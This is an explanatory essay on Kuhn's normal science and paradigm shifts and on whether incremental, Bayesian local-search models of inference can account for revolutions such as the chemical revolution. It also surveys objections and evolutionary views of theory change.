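# Normal science, paradigm shifts, and whether incremental models of inference can explain both

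## Normal science, paradigms, and what an incremental model of inference is

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) explained scientific change in terms of normal science and paradigm shifts. Kuhn took a doctorate in physics at Harvard, then moved into the history of science and later its philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* counts the book among the most cited academic works ever written. The standard view at the time was that researchers add to a growing stock of truths and occasionally correct an error. Kuhn thought this described most research quite well, but not the episodes in which a science changes its foundations.

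Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have built formal models of how a learner gets from evidence to a theory. In many of these models, called incremental models, the learner holds one theory, tries a slight change to it, and keeps the change if the new version does better by some measure. This sounds much like normal science. Researchers disagree about whether the same process could also produce a change of foundations, partly because both sides use the terms loosely.

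### Kuhn's vocabulary

Normal science is research that builds on past achievements which a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its work. Newton's *Principia* was one for students of motion, and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* was one for chemists. Kuhn called these achievements paradigms, but he used the word loosely, and one sympathetic reader found that he used it in at least twenty-two ways. In a 1969 postscript he reduced these to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything members of a scientific community share and take for granted: theories, methods, standards and model solutions. In the narrow sense, it is only the model solutions, for which he introduced the word *exemplars*.

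An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which scientists learn how to approach new ones. Physics students all work through the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, and Kuhn argued that they learn something from these problems that they do not learn from the laws alone. Newton's second law, $f = ma$, becomes $mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$ for a falling body and $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$ for a simple pendulum, and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which the original is hard to recognise. A student can understand a whole chapter and still get stuck on the exercises until they see that a problem is like one they have already solved. Researchers work in the same way. Huygens solved the swing of a solid body by imagining it as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed of water leaving a hole by treating the flow like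 Huygens's pendulum.

Kuhn compared the daily work of normal science to solving a jigsaw puzzle. The solver knows that the pieces make a picture, and knows the rules: use every piece, plain side down, without forcing. A pretty arrangement of loose pieces is not a solution. If the box held random pieces from two different puzzles, there might be no solution, and failing to find one would not be a measure of the solver's skill. Scientists doing normal research expect a solution to exist and know roughly what it will look like. When they fail to find it, they blame the researcher before they blame the theory.

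Kuhn sorted the work of normal science into three kinds. One is determining significant facts. Scientists take the quantities that are revealing according to the paradigm, such as the positions of stars, the wavelengths of light and the boiling points of solutions, and measure them more precisely and in more settings.

Another is matching facts with theory. Scientists can compare a theory directly with observation in fewer places than an outsider would guess. Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, came almost a century after the *Principia*. The matching also takes theoretical work. Newton derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion by ignoring the planets' pull on one another, so his predictions could only be approximate. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on bringing the predictions closer to observation.

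The remaining kind is articulating the theory, which means filling in what it left open. One example is measuring the constant in Newton's law of gravitation. Newton never needed to estimate its size, and a century passed before anyone could measure it. Another example is finding Coulomb's law of electrical attraction. Believers in caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, also did this kind of work when they used experiments to try to decide which version of their theory explained why a gas warms under compression.

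An eighteenth-century puzzle about the moon's motion shows where normal science stops. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, astronomers could derive from his theory only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Some suggested replacing the inverse-square law with one that deviated from it at short distances. Kuhn remarked that this would have changed the paradigm and set a new puzzle, leaving the old one unsolved. Most of the profession waited, and in 1750 Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics used to apply Newton's law, so the law could stand.

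Until then the moon was an anomaly, a result that the paradigm leads scientists not to expect and that resists explanation within it. There are always anomalies, and Kuhn thought a scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom get significant work done. A few become pressing, which may happen because they call a basic generalisation of the theory into question, hold up something of practical importance such as the calendar, or remain unsolved despite the efforts of the ablest people in the field. A crisis can then follow, in which researchers try out divergent versions of the paradigm, argue about fundamentals, and no longer quite agree on what the paradigm is. Sometimes normal science eventually solves the problem, sometimes the community leaves it for a later generation with better tools, and sometimes a rival paradigm appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it.

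If the rival wins, the result is a paradigm shift, or scientific revolution, in which an incompatible paradigm replaces all or part of the old one. Kuhn allowed for revolutions in communities of fewer than twenty-five people that nobody outside would notice. He also held that the paradigms before and after a revolution are incommensurable, meaning that their concepts, standards or ways of seeing lack a common measure, though people can still compare the paradigms.

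### The four parts of an incremental model

A toy problem in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how an incremental model works. When a "magic egg", which has some number of spots and stripes, touches a stick made of segments, the stick changes length. The learner sees six cases and has to find the rule.

The model first needs a language. Here it might contain the numbers of spots, stripes and segments, some whole numbers, and addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every rule built from these belongs to the hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses the model can express. Even in this small example the space is infinite, because a rule can be any length.

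At any moment the model also has a current hypothesis, for example that the new length equals the old length times the number of stripes, plus the number of spots. A rule for proposing changes generates a variant, for instance by swapping a single symbol, and so determines which hypotheses count as close to the current one. Suppose it changes the plus to a minus. A rule for keeping changes then compares the variant with the original. The variant fits all six cases, so the model adopts it. If it had done worse, the model would most likely have returned to the original hypothesis and tried another change.

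Searching in small steps is slow, but large jumps almost never succeed. Bramley and colleagues calculate that a procedure which writes rules from scratch, choosing at random at every branch of a simple grammar, has one chance in 31,104 of producing the correct egg rule. With a grammar rich enough for the "if" and "or" rules that people actually suggest in this task, the chance becomes extremely small. A model whose current rule is only one symbol away from the correct one has a far better chance of finding it. But a model that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, a hypothesis that is better than all its neighbours but not the best in the space. Some models therefore accept a worse hypothesis now and then. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024) models normal science as gradual movement towards a local optimum.

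The rule for keeping changes needs a score, and in many of these models the score is a probability. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in; modellers usually give simpler hypotheses higher priors. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would turn out as it did if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

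$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ the likelihood and $P(h \mid d)$ the posterior. The term $P(d)$ is the probability of the data averaged over every hypothesis in the space, each weighted by its prior. It is the same for all of them, so it drops out of any comparison between two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct egg rule has a prior of 1 in 31,104. A rival rule is that the new length is random, with every whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely. Because the rival is simple, suppose its prior is 1 in 100, which makes it about 311 times as probable as the correct rule at the start. The correct rule predicts each result with certainty, while the rival gives each result a probability of 1/11, so every case multiplies the odds in favor of the correct rule by 11. After two cases the rival is still about 2.6 times as probable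 as the correct rule. After three cases the correct rule is about 4 times as probable as the rival, and after six it is roughly 5,700 times as probable.

Enough evidence can overcome a low prior. But a theory that the language cannot express is outside the hypothesis space and has no prior at all, so no amount of data can make it more probable.

### What it means to work within a paradigm

An incremental model works within a paradigm when its language, the categories of its data and its measure of success all stay fixed. The egg model registers spots, stripes and segments because its designer coded each scene in those terms. If the sticks responded to the temperature of the room, neither the data nor any rule in the language could include it. The designer also chose fit and simplicity as the measure of success.

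Scientists face comparable constraints in normal research. In Kuhn's example, a physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show, using accepted optics, that its readings are the numbers that enter the theory as wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may well conclude that the instrument has measured nothing.

In *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics* (2010), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that Bayesian inference inside a model is roughly normal science, and that a revolution happens when someone checks the model, finds that it does not match reality and replaces it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), which he wrote with Cosma Shalizi, gives an example from his own research on how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. The usual model assumes that redistricting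 shifts the bias by a constant amount, and inference within that model can only sharpen the estimate of that amount. A graph then showed that the assumption was wrong, because the main effect of redistricting was to pull the bias towards zero, whichever party had benefited from it. The researchers wrote a new model, which led to completely different conclusions.

This is a very small revolution by Kuhn's standards, if it is one at all. The replacement was still a regression, it used the same data, and everybody agreed on what a good fit looks like. The case is useful mainly because it shows that whether a change counts as incremental depends on how broadly the model is defined. The change came from outside the model if "the model" covers only regressions with a constant effect, but if it covers regressions in general, the researchers just added one term, which is about as incremental as a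 change can be. Much of the disagreement over larger revolutions also depends on what counts as the model, so it is useful to ask exactly what the designer of any proposed model has fixed in advance.

### Stating, reaching and preferring a new theory

People who ask whether an incremental model can explain a paradigm shift are usually asking three questions. Does the model's hypothesis space contain the new theory? Can the model reach that theory in a realistic time through a chain of permitted changes that its rule for keeping changes would accept? Once it reaches the new theory, would it rank it above the old one if both were still available for comparison?

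A theory can be stated and reached without being preferred. In the case of the moon, a force law that deviates from the inverse square at short distances was easy to state in Newton's terms, and several people reached it. The profession did not prefer it, and turned out to be right. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newtonian predictions, but the explanation that finally succeeded was Einstein's general relativity. A model whose language contains only distance-dependent forces between masses could try one modified force law after another on Mercury, and some might fit rather well. But it could never state that mass curves space and time, so it could neither reach nor prefer Einstein's theory.

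A modeller can fix this particular failure easily. Bramley and colleagues concede that everything a model of this kind can produce is implicit in the language it starts with, but they point out that a tiny language can still be very expressive. A logic with two basic terms is enough to write any computer program, and they count string theory among the things that a mind equipped with such a logic could in principle arrive at. But that doesn't mean a search is likely to find it. The richer the language, the smaller the share of its hypotheses that any search will visit, so a modeller who makes a theory easier to state usually makes it harder for the search to reach.

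Preference is the part that Bayes' rule handles best. Bramley and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as pure selection, since all the hypotheses are already there and the evidence only shifts their probabilities. A calculation showing that the evidence favours Einstein over Newton would therefore not explain how anyone came up with Einstein's theory. Preference also matters before the final comparison, because every intermediate theory has to pass the rule for keeping changes. The calculation also assumes that both camps would accept the same score. Kuhn thought that in a revolution they often would not, since the standards scientists use to judge results in normal science come partly from the paradigm in dispute.

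## Kuhn's case that revolutions are not accumulated refinements

A community that can already explain a phenomenon has little reason to invent a new theory about it. If only the details are missing, normal science fills them in. Kuhn therefore thought that new theories come almost entirely from anomalies. A theory that removes an anomaly has to differ from the old theory somewhere in its predictions, so the two cannot both be true and one has to replace the other. He applied this even to the conservation of energy, which now looks like an addition that links mechanics, heat and electricity. It grew out of a conflict between Newtonian dynamics and the caloric theory of heat, and it became part of science only after physicists had given up the caloric theory.

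This is a good argument against the view that science accumulates truths, but it is much weaker against an incremental model, which replaces its hypothesis whenever it accepts a change. In the egg problem, the rule with a minus sign contradicts the rule with a plus sign, though they differ by only one symbol. Kuhn also didn't object to selection as such, since he compared the choice between theories to natural selection. To show that a revolution is more than a long series of small replacements, he needed the stronger claim that the theories are incommensurable. *Incommensurability and empirical comparability* (Carrier, 2002) describes incommensurability as going beyond mere incompatibility.

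Kuhn argued that a revolution can change the measure of success, the data and the language, all of which an incremental model holds fixed. He described the corresponding standards, perceptions and meanings as incommensurable. He found examples of each in the chemistry of the 1770s and 1780s.

### The chemical revolution

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a constituent that they believed every combustible body contained and gave off as it burned. They thought each metal was an earth combined with phlogiston, and that this shared constituent made metals resemble one another far more than their ores do. When something burns in a closed vessel, the volume of the air shrinks, and chemists held that the released phlogiston spoils the air's elasticity, much as fire spoils a steel spring. The theory also explained the acids that form when sulphur or carbon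 burns.

Roasting a metal leaves a powder that chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. According to the phlogiston theory the metal has lost something, and according to Antoine Lavoisier's theory it has gained something:

$$\text{metal} = \text{calx} + \text{phlogiston} \qquad\qquad \text{calx} = \text{metal} + \text{oxygen}$$

A hundred grams of mercury turn into about 108 grams of red calx, so the phlogiston that left would have to weigh minus 8 grams. A few Islamic chemists knew long ago that some metals gain weight when roasted. In the seventeenth century several investigators concluded that the metal takes something from the air, but most chemists saw no need for that conclusion. A reaction can change a substance's colour, texture and volume, so they saw no reason why it could not change its weight too. Wood loses weight when it burns, and not everyone thought that weight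 measured the quantity of matter.

These answers became harder to defend during the eighteenth century. Chemists used the balance more, learned to trap the gases that reactions gave off, and found more and more cases of weight gain. Newton's theory of gravitation also persuaded them that more weight must mean more matter. They responded by adjusting the theory, suggesting that phlogiston might have negative weight or that particles of fire might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. This looks very much like local search. Each adjustment was small and dealt with the awkward result, but none was the oxygen theory.

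Lavoisier was convinced that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory before he knew of oxygen. In 1772 he left a sealed note with the French Academy saying that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated red calx of mercury, collected the gas it gave off and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided that it was common air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier at first thought it was air itself in a purer state, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this. Lavoisier's concept of oxygen was not quite the modern one either, because he believed that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that became a gas only by combining with caloric.

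The new theory reclassified metals from compounds to elements and calxes from elements to compounds. It removed phlogiston and added oxygen. Lavoisier's 1789 table of simple substances also included light and caloric.

The meaning of "element" changed too, although its definition hardly did. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist whom textbooks often credit with the definition, was paraphrasing a traditional one to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn traced the definition from Aristotle through Lavoisier to modern textbooks, but its connection to theory and laboratory work changed. Older chemists used a small number of "principles", phlogiston among them, to explain why some substances are metallic, acidic or combustible. Lavoisier counted as an element any substance that chemists had not yet managed to break down. According to the phlogiston theory, roasting mercury breaks it down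 by releasing its phlogiston, whereas the oxygen theory holds that roasting combines it with oxygen. Two chemists could therefore agree that an element is a substance nobody can decompose but disagree about whether mercury is one.

Without the principles, chemistry also lost its explanation of why the metals are so alike, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Such explanations returned with quantum mechanics. Philosophers call this kind of loss "Kuhn-loss". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later limited the idea by requiring a new theory to keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, while allowing it to lose some qualitative explanations. The chemical case fits that description well. A rule that accepted a new theory only if it explained everything the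 old one did would have rejected oxygen. Allowing trade-offs could avoid that result, but somebody would have to decide how much a lost explanation is worth.

### Standards and the five values

The two sides in a revolution often disagree about which problems a theory should solve and what counts as a solution. In the later seventeenth century, scientists wanted explanations in terms of the size, shape, position and motion of particles that act on one another by contact. Newton's gravity, understood as an attraction built into matter, looked to them like the "occult qualities" they had just rejected. By the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone accepted innate attraction, and students of electricity could speak of the attractive "virtue" of their fluid without embarrassment. Kuhn denied that standards had risen or fallen. Einstein later explained gravitation, which returned physics,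 in this respect, to standards more like those of Newton's predecessors.

Each side therefore argues for its paradigm partly by standards taken from that paradigm. Kuhn thought such circular arguments could persuade people by showing them what research would be like if they joined. But he denied that they could be "logically or even probabilistically compelling" for anyone who refused to enter the circle. If the standard changes along a stepwise path between paradigms, a step that improves the theory by the later standard may make it worse by the earlier one, and a search guided by the earlier standard would then reject that step.

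Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice of theories to "mob psychology". He replied in a lecture, Kuhn (1972), *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, that he accepted the usual criteria for a good theory. He listed five:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory fits with itself and with other accepted theories about related matters.
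- Scope: it explains much more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed relations between known ones.

Kuhn called these criteria values, because people who share them can apply them differently. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since a stationary earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, against Ptolemy's two, to explain the general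 features of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This second kind of simplicity was less natural to professional astronomers, who calculated positions for a living, but it mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo.

Even accuracy alone may fail to decide. Everyone acknowledged that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. Only the phlogiston theory accounted for the likeness of the metals. Suppose that chemists agree to give oxygen 9 marks for weights and 2 for qualities, and phlogiston 3 and 8. These numbers are invented. If a chemist gives weights a share $w$ of the total importance, and qualities the remaining $1-w$, that chemist prefers oxygen when

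$$9w + 2(1-w) > 3w + 8(1-w), \quad\text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Two chemists can agree on how each theory scores on every value and still choose different theories without either making a mistake. A model with $w$ set at 0.7 selects the oxygen theory, but the modeller settles the point in dispute by choosing that number. Bayesians reply that priors and likelihoods can do much of what the five values do, though people may also start from different priors.

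Kuhn thought it was useful for individual scientists to judge theories differently, because this spreads the risk. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, so a community would get nothing done if it embraced every one, but it would have few revolutions or none if nobody took such risks.

The philosopher John Norton objects, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, that the word "values" suggests that people choose these criteria freely and can legitimately agree to disagree about them. That is a fair complaint about the word, but Kuhn held that anyone doing science is committed to accuracy and the other criteria, and that scientists may differ only in how they apply and weigh them.

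The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem about voting, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, to argue that Kuhn's problem was worse than Kuhn had realised. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B on two values out of three, B beats C, and C beats A, so counting values produces no winner. Arrow's theorem extends the problem to every method of combining rankings that meets a few seemingly reasonable conditions. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that the problem disappears if we take seriously the role Kuhn gave to subjective judgment. The chemists' marks above also avoid the theorem, because they measure how much better one theory is instead of only ranking the two. But they assume a common scale for weights and qualities, and it is hard to see where chemists in the 1780s would have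 got one.

### Perception and the data

Kuhn also claimed that scientists on the two sides of a revolution see different things. He compared the change to seeing a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit, and to adapting to goggles that turn the visual field upside down. One of his historical examples is a stone swinging on a chain. An Aristotelian saw the stone falling with difficulty to its natural resting place, and the relevant quantities were its weight, the height it had been raised to, the time it took to come to rest and the resistance of the air. Galileo saw a pendulum, which almost repeats the same motion forever, and he measured its weight, length, angle and time per swing.

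The difference matters even if their eyes worked in the same way. A table of heights and times to rest contains no periods or angles, so an incremental model given data in that form could not find Galileo's law in it. Galileo was also not simply the more careful observer, since he reported that a swing takes the same time at any width up to 90 degrees to one side, when a 90-degree swing takes about 18 per cent longer than a very small one.

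Laboratory procedures can hide new phenomena in the same way. Priestley and Lavoisier both tested their new gas with the standard test for the "goodness" of air, mixing it with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. By relying on that proportion, they assumed, in effect, that no gas could behave as oxygen does. The result was close to what they expected from common air, so both identified the gas as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas was left.

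In the next generation, John Dalton's atomic theory changed how chemists recorded their results. They had written that the two oxides of carbon contained 56 and 72 per cent oxygen, two numbers with no obvious connection. But 56 parts of oxygen to 44 of carbon is about 1.3 to 1, and 72 to 28 is about 2.6 to 1, so one oxide has twice as much oxygen for the same amount of carbon. Dalton's theory, in which atoms combine in small whole numbers, gave chemists a reason to calculate these ratios.

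Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter whose views were close to Dalton's, also made measurements that contradicted Dalton's theory. He found a ratio of 1.47 to 1 for the two oxides of copper, where the theory required 2 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and took almost another generation to bring the measurements into line. A model that treated the copper data as accurate would have wrongly counted them against the theory just as chemists were adopting it.

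Perception is still the weakest part of the case. Kuhn admitted that the psychological experiments were only suggestive, because an experimenter can tell the subject what was really on the card and nobody can do that for a scientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds some of his examples stretched, such as the claim that Lavoisier *saw* oxygen where Priestley saw air without phlogiston, since both men could read the same weight from a balance. The examples are more convincing as evidence that theories affect what people measure and how they record it. That is a real obstacle for a model of inference, but a modeller could reduce it by supplying less processed data, which would require a much larger search.

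### Meanings and kinds

Physics seems to offer an easy objection to the idea that meanings change. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the momentum of a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. When $v$ is much smaller than $c$, the square root is almost exactly 1 and the formula becomes Newton's $p = mv$. Newton's theory then looks like a special case of Einstein's, correct for slow bodies and needing only an improvement for fast ones.

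Kuhn answered that the derivation produces equations that look like Newton's but still refer to Einstein's space, time and mass. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. He also argued that one could save phlogiston the same way that defenders save Newton, by restricting the theory to cases where it works. Scientists who never trusted a theory beyond its tested range, he added, would find no anomalies and would stop learning. The mathematics is still a problem for him, because Newton's formula changes continuously into Einstein's if one treats $1/c^2$ as an adjustable number and increases it from zero. Kuhn's best reply is that the old theory can be transformed into a special case of the new one only with hindsight, guided by the new theory, because someone who has only $p = mv$ does not know which number to adjust.

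In 1962 Kuhn described these changes as sweeping. Space, time, matter and force belonged to one web of concepts, and scientists had to refit the whole web to nature. A transition between incommensurable paradigms had to happen "all at once (though not necessarily in an instant) or not at all". His later claims were more limited. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he claimed that some terms of one theory cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), he described incommensurability as a failure of translation confined to the areas where two communities sort things into different kinds.

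According to McDonough (2003), Kuhn came in his last fifteen years to place the problem specifically in kind terms, the words that name a science's natural classes. Under what he called the no-overlap principle, two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" may both apply to the same animal because all dogs are mammals, but no kind may contain only some dogs and only some cats.

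For Ptolemy's followers, the planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicans removed the sun and the moon and added the earth. The two classes share five members, but neither contains the other, so one working vocabulary cannot keep both as kinds. Calling them "planet-1" and "planet-2" would not have solved the problem, because a kind term carries expectations about how its members behave, and anyone who put Mars in both classes would have had two conflicting sets of expectations about it. Astronomers had to change "planet", "star" and "earth" together. Chemists also had to change related terms together when they came to treat metals, rather than calxes, as the simpler substances, and again when Dalton's followers reclassified salt water as a mixture instead of a compound.

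Kuhn's most precise reason for doubting a stepwise path is that the terms in some areas may depend on one another. If they do, changing one at a time produces intermediate theories that classify things inconsistently, and a sensible rule for keeping changes would reject them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* adds that, on Kuhn's later view, some sentences of a new theory are nonsense in the older vocabulary. An incremental model would therefore have no prior probability for those sentences.

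But the narrower claim also concedes that most of the vocabulary survives a revolution and that the terms that change are a small connected group. A computer language can define both classes of planets as lists in two lines, because the no-overlap principle governs the kinds that a community uses for explanation and prediction, and overlapping lists are logically consistent. Kuhn's argument therefore shows that several changes must happen together, which makes the search harder, but it does not show that everything must change or that a model could never express the result.

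### Objections and replies

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher and a pioneer of computing with language, was sympathetic to Kuhn but complained that he used the word "paradigm" in twenty-one senses. Kuhn's postscript gives her count as twenty-two. Her objection has some force here, because "the paradigm changed" explains very little if a paradigm can be a law, a textbook, an instrument or a whole view of the world. Kuhn blamed most of the variety on inconsistent style. He separated out exemplars and divided the broader sense into parts that include shared equations, models of what the world is like, and values.

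That division clarified one of his claims. Some shared equations only state how known quantities are related, such as the law that gives the heat from an electric current, while others also help define their terms. Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage and resistance, could not have been right if "current" and "resistance" had kept their old meanings, and Kuhn thought this was why physicists resisted it so strongly. He suspected that every revolution involves giving up some statement that had worked partly as a definition. The division also raised the question of whether the parts have to change together, which Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan took up.

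In a 1974 essay, the American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the very idea of rival conceptual schemes. He argued that if two groups have different schemes, their languages must resist translation into each other. If nothing in the other group's language can be translated, an observer has no good reason to think the noises are a language at all. If only part of it resists translation, the observer has to start from the part that does translate, and can do so only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. The observer can then explain any remaining mismatch as a difference in belief or in what a word means, and nothing settles which it is. Davidson also remarked that Kuhn described superseded science perfectly well in modern English.

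Kuhn's defence was that learning a language differs from translating it. A historian can learn to think in terms of phlogiston and teach readers to do so, even if no modern phrase means the same as the old word. Kuhn had also insisted that communication across a revolution is partial, which implies that some of it succeeds. These points answer Davidson's argument about total failure of translation, which Kuhn did not claim. Davidson's argument about partial failure is harder to answer. If no sharp line separates a change of belief from a change of concept, a model that only revises beliefs might still be able to revise concepts.

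Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, illustrated the objection in 1978 by translating statements about phlogiston case by case. When Priestley described breathing "dephlogisticated air", the phrase referred to oxygen, because that is what he had breathed. When he explained that it was air without the substance that burning bodies give off, the phrase referred to nothing, because no such substance exists. A modern reader can translate Priestley's writings this way and identify what he got right.

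Kuhn accepted that a historian could often work out what the words referred to, but he denied that the result was a translation. One word of Priestley's becomes several unrelated modern phrases, or sometimes nothing, so the reader no longer sees why Priestley thought his statements about burning, breathing and metals supported one another. Likewise, replacing "phlogiston" with "minus oxygen" turns one equation for roasting a metal into the other and keeps all the weights correct, but it loses the explanation that metals are alike because they share an ingredient.

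Kitcher seems right that the two theories can be compared. If people can say in modern terms what Priestley observed, they can use his observations to judge both theories. But the translator already knows about oxygen, so the translation helps someone prefer the new theory and does not explain how anyone reached it.

In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. Lavoisier's system also had serious faults. It made oxygen the source of acidity, although hydrochloric acid contains none, and it explained the heat of burning by caloric, which does not exist. The evidence from weights was decisive mainly for chemists who already thought chemistry was about the composition of substances by weight. Chang thinks chemists would have done better to keep both systems, and that phlogiston might have led them sooner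 to ideas about chemical energy and electrons.

Chang largely agrees with Kuhn about standards but disagrees about whether a science needs a single paradigm. Kuhn would answer that commitment to one paradigm lets researchers work in enough detail to find its faults. Kuhn also wrote that few of Lavoisier's contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade before concluding that his theory fitted the observations better, although Chang's historical work describes a slower and more mixed reception. The claim about what chemists missed by abandoning phlogiston remains a conjecture, because nobody can rerun the history of chemistry with phlogiston retained. But the lost explanation of the metals does show that Lavoisier's theory was not better in every respect when chemists adopted it.

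## The evolutionary view: large changes as long chains of small ones

Chemistry changed enormously between 1770 and 1800, but the chemists of the time lived through the change one step at a time. Similarly, a whale looks nothing like its four-legged ancestor, yet no animal in the line between them differed much from its parents. Several philosophers and psychologists think theories also develop this way, through small variations that people try out and mostly discard. If so, an incremental model might be able to explain a paradigm shift without any extra mechanism, given enough time.

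### From Campbell to Kuhn

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave this view its best-known formula, "blind variation and selective retention", in 1960. The process needs a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those that succeed. Campbell called variation blind if a correct variant is no more likely to appear when someone needs it than an incorrect one. He also ruled out correcting earlier errors, so a learner who tries something lower because the last attempt was too high is not varying blindly.

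People often do better than this, and Bramley and colleagues illustrate Campbell's explanation with his example of eyesight. Eyes let an animal look before it moves, so it doesn't have to explore by moving around at random. But eyes are themselves a product of earlier blind variation, which led to the use of light as a substitute for movement that takes less effort. Campbell thought that every method that seems to involve foresight likewise draws on knowledge gained from earlier trials, and that beyond that knowledge the search is blind again.

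Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that scientists should try to refute their theories, compared the choice of theories to natural selection in 1934. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he described the growth of knowledge as a repeating cycle in which a problem ($P_1$) leads to a tentative theory ($TT$), tests eliminate errors ($EE$), and a new problem ($P_2$) emerges. He thought that an amoeba and Einstein both work by trial and error, but an amoeba dies of its mistakes, while Einstein could look for the mistakes in a theory and abandon it.

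The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the comparison with evolution to argue against Kuhn. In *Human Understanding* (1972) he treated a science as a population of concepts, in which researchers keep proposing variants and the community keeps a few of them. He pointed out that the Copernican revolution took about a century and a half, and that astronomers argued over every step. He also conceded that science differs from biology in an important way, because mutations occur without regard to what will help an organism survive, whereas scientists know roughly what their colleagues will accept and propose variants accordingly.

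Kuhn ended *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* with an evolutionary comparison. Many of Darwin's readers could accept that species change but found it much harder to accept that the change has no goal. Kuhn suggested that science also moves away from its primitive beginnings without moving towards a final truth, and that a revolution ends when the community selects the fittest way of doing future research. He warned against pushing the analogy too far. Still, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he believed it was the right framework for discussing progress and felt that nobody took it seriously.

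This picture has an advantage over the incremental models described so far because natural selection has no fixed measure of success. What helps an animal survive depends on where and when it lives. The earliest ancestor of the eye was probably a layer of cells that could only detect the direction of light, and it spread because that was useful at the time. If science works the same way, each new theory has to satisfy only the standards of its own day, and those standards can change along with the theories. Kuhn's point that revolutions alter the standards would then be less of an obstacle to a gradual path.

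From the mid-1980s Kuhn reworked the analogy. He wrote in *The Road Since Structure* that he had long compared a revolution to a mutation but now compared it to speciation, the splitting of one species into two. He argued that groups of scientists become separate specialties when their vocabularies differ too much for them to communicate fully, much as populations become separate species when they can no longer interbreed. In his view, incommensurability separates the specialties, and science branches like a tree into more and more of them.

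Kuhn wanted the analogy with speciation to support incommensurability, but it also supports the gradualist view. Two populations can each change a little in every generation until they can no longer interbreed, and no single mutation has to be large. Incommensurability between two theories therefore does not prove that anyone jumped from one to the other. The analogy fits the splitting of a field into specialties better than it fits the replacement of phlogiston theory. The phlogiston chemists did not found a lasting specialty, and most of them or their students adopted the oxygen theory.

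### Neurath's ship

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared theorists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, with no dry dock where they could take it apart and start again. When they remove a beam they have to replace it at once, and the rest of the ship must keep them afloat while they work. After enough repairs the whole ship could be new. The philosopher W. V. Quine made the image famous, and it fits an argument he shared with the physicist Pierre Duhem that no hypothesis can be tested alone, because every test also relies on other assumptions. For example, chemists could count the weight of a calx as evidence against phlogiston only if they assumed that weight measures the quantity of matter.

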